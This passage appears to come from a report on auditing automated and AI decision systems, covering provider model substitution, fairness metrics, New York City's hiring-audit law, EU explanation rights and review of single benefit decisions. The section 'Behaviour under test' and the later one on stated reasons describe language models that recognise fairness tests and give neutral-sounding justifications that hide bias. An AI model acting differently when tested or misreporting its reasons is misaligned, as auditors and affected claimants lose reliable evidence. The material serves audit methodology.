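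Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Two of the providers they contacted replied, but neither would give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It also works only if the API reports probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway did so.

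Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI, whereas Ristea and Mavroudis recorded shifting codes there. The results may differ because the studies covered different months, or because Chauvin and colleagues raised an alarm only when their measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. OpenAI may well have been moving requests between servers in ways that barely affected the answers.

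Resellers are a bigger worry. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to resell access to leading models, and found 187 academic papers that had used them. Of 24 endpoints tested from three of these services, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API, while the model resellers offered under that name scored about 37 per cent. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check doesn't prove which model answered or that the seller meant to deceive, and that passing once doesn't show that later requests will reach the same model.

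A dishonest provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all of a model's answers slightly, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers very unlike the rest. The method scores how surprising each answer would be coming from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, and counts the answers that still stand out. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. A version of the 2024 test, adapted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, did not reach that rate in any set-up.

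In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, *API-TAIL* detected nothing at that rate. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model, so the method can't be used to audit most of the leading commercial ones.

A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can send them to the right model and everyone else's to a cheaper one, so the auditor's prompts have to look like ordinary traffic. Even then, tests may miss a substitution. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's characteristic responses. Tests of outputs can therefore expose many substitutions, particularly careless ones, but they can't prove which model a determined provider is using.

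### Systems built from several vendors' parts

The benefits office might buy software from one vendor to read payslips, rent a language model from another to summarise claimants' letters, and pass the results to its own model. An update to the payslip software might then make it report pay before tax instead of after tax. The office's model would start refusing people whose income is below the limit, even though the office's own files would have the same hashes as before and replaying the logged inputs would give the same decisions.

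To catch this, the auditor has to test the whole chain by entering a real payslip with a known correct result and checking the final decision. The office should repeat the test whenever any vendor changes anything, so its contracts need to require notice of updates. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* also proposes that agencies record their rights to audit a vendor and obtain its data. If a vendor withholds information as a trade secret, the agency would have to explain what is missing and why.

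Researchers have given these connections much less attention than the models. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents published up to late 2024 and found only 58 that treated system integration as central to an audit. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a method without applying an existing one. Only six looked at compatibility, such as whether the parts ran matching software versions, and 15 described outside vendors taking part. Some claimed to audit a system but measured only the accuracy of its model.

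Davis and colleagues identify three places where integration can fail. Parts of one system may not fit together, as with the payslip reader. A system may not fit the people and workplace around it, for instance if caseworkers misread its scores. And one AI system may pass bad information to another, as would happen if the rented language model left a disability out of its summary. In this third case, auditors often examine the supplier and the customer separately, which risks the same kind of gap as the misread rent figures. The customer usually can't see how the supplier built the model, and the supplier may know little about how its customers use it.

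Aviation has required audits of integration for decades, though they have not always worked. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses that blamed the crashes on a control software update that Boeing had introduced without adequate review, and on poor training of pilots in how to respond to the software's errors.

An auditor who can't examine a vendor directly may have to rely on the vendor's SOC 2 report. It should be a Type 2 report that covers the product the office uses and the period under audit. A report on the year to 31 December provides no evidence about an update the vendor released the following February.

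## Auditing decisions in bulk

An auditor who can't see how a vendor built or maintains its software can still study its decisions. In a paired test, the auditor submits cases that are alike except in one trait and sees whether the decision changes. In a records analysis, the auditor compares the system's past decisions about real people between groups.

### Paired tests

Paired tests come from social scientists' résumé experiments. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago under typically White and typically Black names. They reported in 2004 that the White names got 50 per cent more callbacks, as Mökander recounts. Employers called back about 9.7 per cent of applicants with White names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black names.

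An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so researchers have to vary the details. Software is easier to test because an auditor can submit identical cases thousands of times. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

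Pairs that get the same answer twice contribute nothing to the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510, divided by all 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test asks whether so uneven a split could plausibly be chance:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

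Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues read this as a reversal between generations of models, which is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran a paired test on lending. They gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. One version described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other substituted figures for a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were the same in both.

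Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one Llama model refused about 55 per cent of the original applications and 34 per cent of the altered ones. The fourth model, from the French company Mistral, refused both versions at nearly the same rate. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the applicant from the minority neighbourhood. Applicants use those reasons to decide what to fix before they apply again, so an auditor who looked only at approval rates would have missed a real difference in treatment.

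These gaps may be a different size in real lending. The researchers told the models what percentage of each neighbourhood belonged to a minority, which a lender might not do, and they didn't test any applications that a lender had approved. Instructing the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

In the benefits office, an auditor could enter the same household twice, once with its income recorded as wages and once with the same amount recorded as profit from a business with large takings. A difference in the answers would expose the model's mistake about self-employed people within minutes. But a paired test covers only the trait the auditor changes. If the auditor changes a claimant's recorded ethnicity but not the address, a model that relies on the address will give the same answer both times, even if it refuses far more people from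 one ethnic group in practice.

### Records analysis and group measures

An auditor who analyses records should choose the period and the groups before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor can easily keep trying combinations until one looks good. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this "discrimination-hacking". The benefits office's decision log already contains the approval rates, but to measure errors, somebody has to decide claims again.

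Suppose the auditor draws 400 claims from employees and 400 from self-employed people, and experienced caseworkers decide them all again from the original documents. In each group, 200 people turn out to qualify.

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified and approved | 194 | 174 |
| Qualified but refused | 6 | 26 |
| Did not qualify but approved | 6 | 6 |
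| Did not qualify and refused | 194 | 194 |
| Selection rate | 200/400 = 50% | 180/400 = 45% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 6/200 = 3% | 26/200 = 13% |
| Wrongful approval rate | 6/200 = 3% | 6/200 = 3% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model approves. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of people the model refuses even though they qualify, and the wrongful approval rate is the share it approves even though they don't.

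Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, US employment regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Self-employed claimants pass easily with a ratio of 0.90, yet the model wrongly refuses them more than four times as often as it does employees. A group can also fail the test when the model makes no mistakes. If only 140 of 400 students qualified and the model decided every claim correctly, their selection rate would be 35 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for employees, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70.

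The result also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. Agarwal and colleagues report that in 2023 US lenders refused 16.6 per cent of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8 per cent of non-Hispanic White applicants, which made Black applicants nearly three times as likely to be refused. But the approval rates were 83.4 and 94.2 per cent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.89.

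Neither figure accounts for differences in the applicants' finances. To do that, an auditor compares people with similar incomes, debts and credit scores, or fits a statistical model that adjusts for them. Agarwal and colleagues cite research that found racial gaps in mortgage refusals even after such adjustments. A poorly chosen adjustment can hide errors. If the benefits auditor compared only people with the same income figure in the model's input, the wrongful refusals of self-employed claimants would look justified, because the input overstated their incomes.

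### How many decisions a comparison needs

In the table, the model approved 50 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other. Even if it treated both groups alike, samples of 400 from each would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The rare-failure formula doesn't help here because it is used to rule out a single failure rate, and the auditor wants to compare two approval rates.

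Auditors commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. In a normal distribution, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 50 and 45 per cent, this gives

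n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The size of the gap affects the required sample size most because the formula squares it. Detecting a gap of ten points, between 50 and 40 per cent, requires about 380 people per group, while a gap of 2.5 points requires about 6,260. The difference in wrongful refusals, 3 against 13 per cent, is large enough to detect with about 110 qualifying claimants per group.

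The office decides around 4,000 claims from self-employed people a year, so the log is big enough to compare their approval rate with that of other applicants. Smaller groups are harder to audit. Perhaps 200 applicants a year are both self-employed and disabled. Comparing them with everyone else roughly halves the number needed from the small group, but the auditor would still have to wait about four years to detect a five-point gap in approval rates reliably, and the office may have replaced the model by then.

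A paired test needs fewer cases because the two members of a pair differ only in the trait being tested. If one pair in ten gets two different answers, about 310 pairs, or 620 applications, are enough to detect a five-point gap, compared with 3,120 applications in an unpaired test.

An auditor who makes many comparisons needs a stricter standard for each. Across 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent level, one false alarm is likely even if the system treats everybody alike. Of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, two had statistically significant racial gaps when considered individually, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of models tested. Very large samples make even tiny gaps statistically significant, so the auditor has to judge whether a difference of, say, 0.4 percentage points matters.

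### Missing right answers for people refused

The benefits auditor could fill in every cell of the table because the caseworkers could look up the right answer for refused claims as well as approved ones. A lender usually can't fill in the whole table. If it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those 600 default, it knows that 5 per cent of its approvals went wrong, but it never finds out which of the 400 people it refused would have repaid.

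If none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the lender wrongly refused nobody. If all 400 would have, it wrongly refused 400 of the 970 good risks, or 41 per cent. The records are consistent with either figure and anything in between. Employers have the same problem with candidates they never hire.

The lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see who repays. This costs money and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't manage. Successful appeals reveal a few wrong refusals more cheaply, but people who appeal may differ from people who don't.

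Researchers sometimes use an earlier human decision as the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues treat the reasons lenders gave for refusals as ground truth, and find that the models' reasons match them poorly. But they also cite evidence that lenders themselves give different reasons to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants. A poor match therefore shows that the models and the lenders disagree, but not which is wrong.

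### COMPAS and conflicting measures of fairness

Even with complete data, two auditors can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different measures. COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had classed Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

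Both can be true at once. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, and suppose that 500 people in group A reoffend but only 300 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffended | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffended | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Did not reoffend but labelled high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

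Each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, as Northpointe's standard requires. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as someone in group B who will not reoffend, the kind of gap ProPublica criticised.

The conflict comes from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, and v the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right. In a group of N people, the tool correctly labels Nps reoffenders as high risk. Those are a fraction v of all its high-risk labels, so it must also have labelled Nps(1 − v)/v people wrongly. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

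false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

If v and s are the same in both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the high-risk label is never wrong. Developers can equalise the false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but then another measure becomes unequal, and treating the groups differently may be illegal.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* describes an auditing tool called AVOIR that confirmed either ProPublica's claim or Northpointe's, depending on which definition of fairness the user entered, so more data would not have settled the dispute. Somebody has to choose the criterion before the audit, and it should reflect the harm a wrong decision does. At the benefits office, the most serious harm is probably refusing money to people who qualify, so the wrongful refusal rate is a better main measure than the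 impact ratio. Recorded outcomes can also be biased. Police records of reoffending, for example, depend partly on whom the police arrest.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required audits of decisions in bulk since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates or choose staff for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor doesn't have to look at how the vendor built the tool or check whether it picks people who can do the job.

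For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities at the cut-off an employer actually uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

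For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to candidates from only 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do.

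The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that plaintiffs could use a low impact ratio in a discrimination lawsuit, so an employer's lawyers may decide that publishing nothing is less risky. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, some for groups so small that chance could explain a low ratio.

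Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex and all were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27 to 60 per cent, and the ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Across the audits that disclosed enough information, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, since it puts every unidentified applicant in the same group. When the researchers assumed that unidentified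 applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and some generated applicants' scores at random, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats people. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of auditing. Some auditors said they had struggled to get the data they needed.

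Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The review was a process audit of the department that included a small decision audit. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

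The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that its new commissioner's priorities include algorithmic decisions. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still omit error rates unless the city required audits to include them.

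### Behaviour under test

A paired test shows how a system treats the auditor's cases, but auditors usually want to know how it treats everyone else's. The system can treat them differently by design, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, or because the test cases don't resemble real ones.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender, and warned the models against bias. The models showed little bias in a simple set-up, but this changed when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and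 female candidates. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding justifications, so an auditor reading them would not have spotted the bias.

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. In one arrangement, the models ranked four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. They ranked all four applicants equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time.

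The models also ranked applicants equal when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties, so the equal rankings don't establish that the models were hiding a preference. The result doesn't show whether recognising the test changed the models' behaviour, but it does show that a test this obvious can't measure much.

Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. When the models described these requests in their own words, only 2 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a fairness test. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 70 per cent of the disguised requests, but also for 74 per cent of similar requests that made no racial comparison. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has recognised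 a test should therefore avoid suggesting the answer.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers then planted artificial biases of known size in the triage rankings to check whether their method could detect them. It recovered the large ones well but not the smallest, so the audit could have missed small biases. The order of the list affected rankings at least as much as race did, and the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place. Auditors should therefore shuffle the order of candidates in any ranking test.

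These results don't necessarily contradict the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. The later study used newer models but also much barer prompts, and bare prompts had hidden the bias in the earlier study. To audit a particular employer's hiring tool, an auditor needs that employer's instructions, settings and job descriptions.

The benefits office's model receives only figures from a form, so it can't detect an audit unless somebody programs it to. The caseworkers who check its refusals might, especially if 50 claims with unfamiliar names arrive on the morning an auditor visits. The auditor can spread test claims over several weeks, send them through the usual channels, and compare the results with decisions the office made before it knew about the audit. Those earlier decisions are hard to stage if the auditor, not the office, chooses which records to examine.

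## Reviewing a single decision

A bulk audit can show that a model refuses 13 per cent of self-employed people who qualify, but not whether it wrongly refused a particular childminder. Suppose the benefits office's income limit is €1,600 a month. The childminder takes €2,100 a month from parents and spends €700 of it on food, toys and insurance, which leaves a profit of €1,400. The office's letter gives "income above the limit" as the reason for refusing the claim.

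### From the file to a fresh decision

The reviewer first recovers the inputs the model received for the decision, and the model version and settings that processed them. Galdon Clavell's checklist covers whether an organisation can trace its input, intermediate and output data, and whether its version history records the parameters used in training. If the office has overwritten the inputs, the reviewer can check the decision only against the facts and the law, and reports the missing record as a finding about the office's process.

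Next, the reviewer runs the stored inputs through the same version. If the model approves the claim, the log may be wrong, the office may have used another version, or a caseworker may have changed the result. Until the office has ruled these out, nobody can attribute the refusal to the model. A language model can also give different answers on different runs, so the reviewer might run the claim 100 times. If the model refuses 70 times and approves 30, the outcome depended partly on chance, which is a defect whatever the childminder earns. If it refuses all 100 times, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the approval rate is below 3 per cent.

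The reviewer then checks each input against the evidence. The model received €2,100 as the childminder's monthly income, but the accounts list that amount as takings, so a reviewer who only matched numbers would miss the mistake. If the childminder has no receipts for the €700, the reviewer can conclude that the refusal fitted the available evidence, but not that it was right. The date each document arrived also matters, because receipts that turn up a month later may show that the decision was wrong without showing that anyone handled the claim badly.

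To check the rule, the reviewer looks up what counted as income under the law on the date of the claim, which in this example is profit. In a hand-written program, the reviewer could find the line that applies the limit. The benefits model learned from old files and has no such line, so the reviewer can compare its result with the law but can't see how the model reached it. Sometimes the law is unclear, for instance on whether the childminder's car is a business cost. The reviewer should report the result under each reading and leave the choice to a court or tribunal.

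An experienced caseworker now decides the claim afresh from the original documents, without seeing the model's output. Hiding the outcome is hard because files usually reach a reviewer after a refusal, and the caseworker knows that. The office can remove the refusal letter and mix in some approved claims. If the caseworker approves the childminder's claim, the model was probably wrong, though caseworkers also make mistakes and a second caseworker may need to settle the matter. If everyone available has already seen the refusal, the second opinion won't be independent.

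Finally, the reviewer changes one fact and runs the model again. With an income of €1,400 the model approves the claim, so the income figure made the difference. If the model had still refused, income could still have mattered. For example, if the office had also mistakenly recorded savings of €40,000, well above a separate limit, the model would approve the claim only after both figures were corrected. The reviewer therefore has to try combinations of changes, which soon become numerous. The test also shows only which facts affect the model, not whether the law allows it to use them.

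### Wrong, improper or open to disagreement

A decision is wrong if the facts and the law don't support its result. It is improper if the office broke its own rules or the law in reaching it, even if the result is right. Reasonable officials differ on some decisions, and a reviewer who would have decided such a case differently has not found an error.

| Refused claim | Was the result right? | Did the office reach it properly? |
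|---|---|---|
| Childminder whose takings the model counted as income | No | No |
| Worker whose record shows a colleague's wages, despite every reasonable check | No | Yes |
| Claimant far above the income limit, whose refusal skipped the required second reading | Yes | No |
| Two flatmates who share meals and a bank account, refused as a couple | Reasonable officials differ | Yes |

The childminder and the worker are owed money, but the claimant above the limit is owed a proper review of the file, which will probably end in another refusal.

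Competent officials often disagree. GAO, which audits US government programmes for Congress, reported in *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) that the Department of Veterans Affairs acknowledged that in many cases equally competent adjudicators could review the same evidence and reach different decisions. The department did not systematically measure how much their decisions differed, so it had little basis for telling an error from a difference of opinion.

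The benefits office could measure this by giving the flatmates' file to ten caseworkers. If six conclude that the flatmates are a couple and four don't, the refusal is within the reasonable range. If nine approve the claim and the tenth refuses it after misreading the tenancy agreement, the refusal is a mistake. The reviewer therefore needs the caseworkers' reasons as well as their decisions.

A model can do harm even when each of its decisions is one that a reasonable caseworker could have made. If 500 similar claims were divided among caseworkers, and six in ten caseworkers would refuse such a claim while four in ten would approve it, about 200 claims would be approved. A model that always takes the stricter view would approve none. Each refusal would pass an individual review, so a reviewer would have to look at the claims together to notice that the office had in effect adopted a stricter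 rule.

Courts might not decide the facts afresh either. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* observes that when US courts examine the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct. A claimant who loses under that test learns only that the refusal was defensible, while a case review could establish more.

### What a claimant can demand in law

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more than it already had. The information it had given CK, including a score, indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

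An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. The new court's expert thought the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the explanation.

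The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to their data, clearly enough for them to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

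According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

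An explanation of this kind helps a claimant argue their case, but doesn't let them check whether the explanation is true. CK received a reassuring account that didn't match the decision, and a shorter, clearer account could be just as false. Checking an account requires the sort of material the expert asked for. If that material includes trade secrets or other people's data, the authority or the court may have to do the checking.

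A company can sometimes choose between true explanations of the same decision. For example, a points system might give 2 points for every €100 of monthly income and 3 for every €1,000 of savings, and refuse anyone above 50. Someone with an income of €2,100 and savings of €4,000 has 42 + 12 = 54 points. They would have been approved if their income were €200 lower or their savings €2,000 lower. The company could truthfully mention either, and might prefer the figure that is harder to dispute.

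The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The benefits office may not be able to avoid it by arguing that a second reader is involved, if that reader almost always follows the model. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains.

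Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

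Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter but not Article 86, which is in the ninth. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address.

Claimants may still struggle to use the right. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and for uses such as welfare they apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then, an office could argue that it has no "high-risk" system to explain. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court may have to decide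 whether these provisions delay Article 86 in practice.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Suppose the office used a language model and asked it why it had refused the childminder. The model would generate its answer as it generates any other text, based on the many examples of good reasons it learned from, so the answer may not describe the computation behind the refusal. Reasoning that a model writes out before it decides may not describe that computation either, since other features of the prompt can influence both the reasoning and the decision.

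In hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks in 2025, biased models gave neutral-sounding justifications for their decisions. In a 2026 mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues, one model usually gave more reasons for refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods. The applications differed only in neighbourhood, so the extra reasons can't have come from the applicants' finances, whatever they appeared to be about.

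These studies found the mismatch by comparing many cases. A reviewer with one file can only test the reason given. If the letter gives missing paperwork as the reason, the reviewer adds the paperwork and runs the claim again. If the model now approves the claim, the paperwork mattered, though other facts may have mattered too. If the model still refuses, the reason is at best incomplete, and a claimant who supplied the paperwork would have wasted the effort. When the office can't rerun the model, the reviewer should investigate the stated reason rather than accept it as evidence of what happened.

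### Why human reviewers tend to agree with the machine

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. The second reader at the benefits office has several reasons to accept the model's refusals. If 95 per cent of them are right, someone who checks 20 a day will see about one mistake a day, and days without any will make careful checking feel pointless. Agreeing may take one click, while overruling the model requires a written explanation. A reader who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will probably be blamed alone. Seeing the refusal first also encourages the reader to look for facts that support it.

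A high rate of agreement doesn't prove bias, because a perfectly careful reader would also uphold 95 per cent of those refusals. To measure the bias, the office could take 200 refusals it knows are wrong and give 100 to readers with the model's output and 100 to other readers without it. Suppose readers correct 60 of the refusals shown with the output and 85 of those shown without it. Chance would very rarely produce a gap of 25 points, so seeing the output probably caused readers to miss mistakes. The office should also include some correct refusals, to check whether readers who don't see the output overturn more of those too.

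The easiest remedy is to have readers record their own decision before they see the model's. This uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save, so an office might do it only for a random sample of claims and for claims where a mistake would make a family lose its home.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on whether review improves decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over US veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board had a team of full-time lawyers review a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's stated aims were to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions reversed on appeal.

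Random selection made this a natural experiment, in which ordinary events create something close to a controlled trial. Reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been alike on average, so any later difference between them would have come from the review. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Even 5 per cent of those cases is 30,000, enough to detect a change of about one percentage point in the share of decisions that veterans appealed.

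Ho and colleagues concluded from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because pursuing a good accuracy score conflicted with correcting errors. An office that reports the share of drafts in which its reviewers found no error looks better when they find fewer errors. In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress and other overseers with "the appearance of accuracy". Ames had headed the office that ran the reviews.

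The Board continued to report high scores. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that the Board claimed 94 per cent accuracy for 2018, when it decided 85,288 cases, up from 52,661 the year before. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes Ames calling the score "an essentially arbitrary number". In a later review, GAO found that the Board was checking a random sample of draft decisions each month and tracking the outcomes of its decisions on appeal, but had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

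Human judges wrote these decisions, so the study can't show how well lawyers would catch a model's mistakes. But a benefits office would have much the same incentive problem if it judged its second readers by how often they found the model correct. The office could also use the study's method, randomly assigning some refusals to an extra reading and checking whether fewer of those claimants later won appeals.

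A model's errors may be easier to correct than a judge's. A memo about a judge's draft fixes that draft, but the judge may not remember it next time. If a reviewer traces the refusal of the childminder's claim to how the model treats business takings, the developers can correct the model for every self-employed claimant. But someone has to look for the cause, and GAO found that the Board had not fully done this.

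### Appeals and random review

Appeals can supply case reviews with little extra work, since claimants choose the cases and a tribunal examines them. But the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people an office has treated wrongly. Some don't know they can appeal, can't spare the time, or believe a letter that gives a plausible reason. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) make a related point about American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They argue that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, must cover how courts organise themselves to decide large numbers of cases accurately, as well as the opportunities they offer to people who are able to use them.

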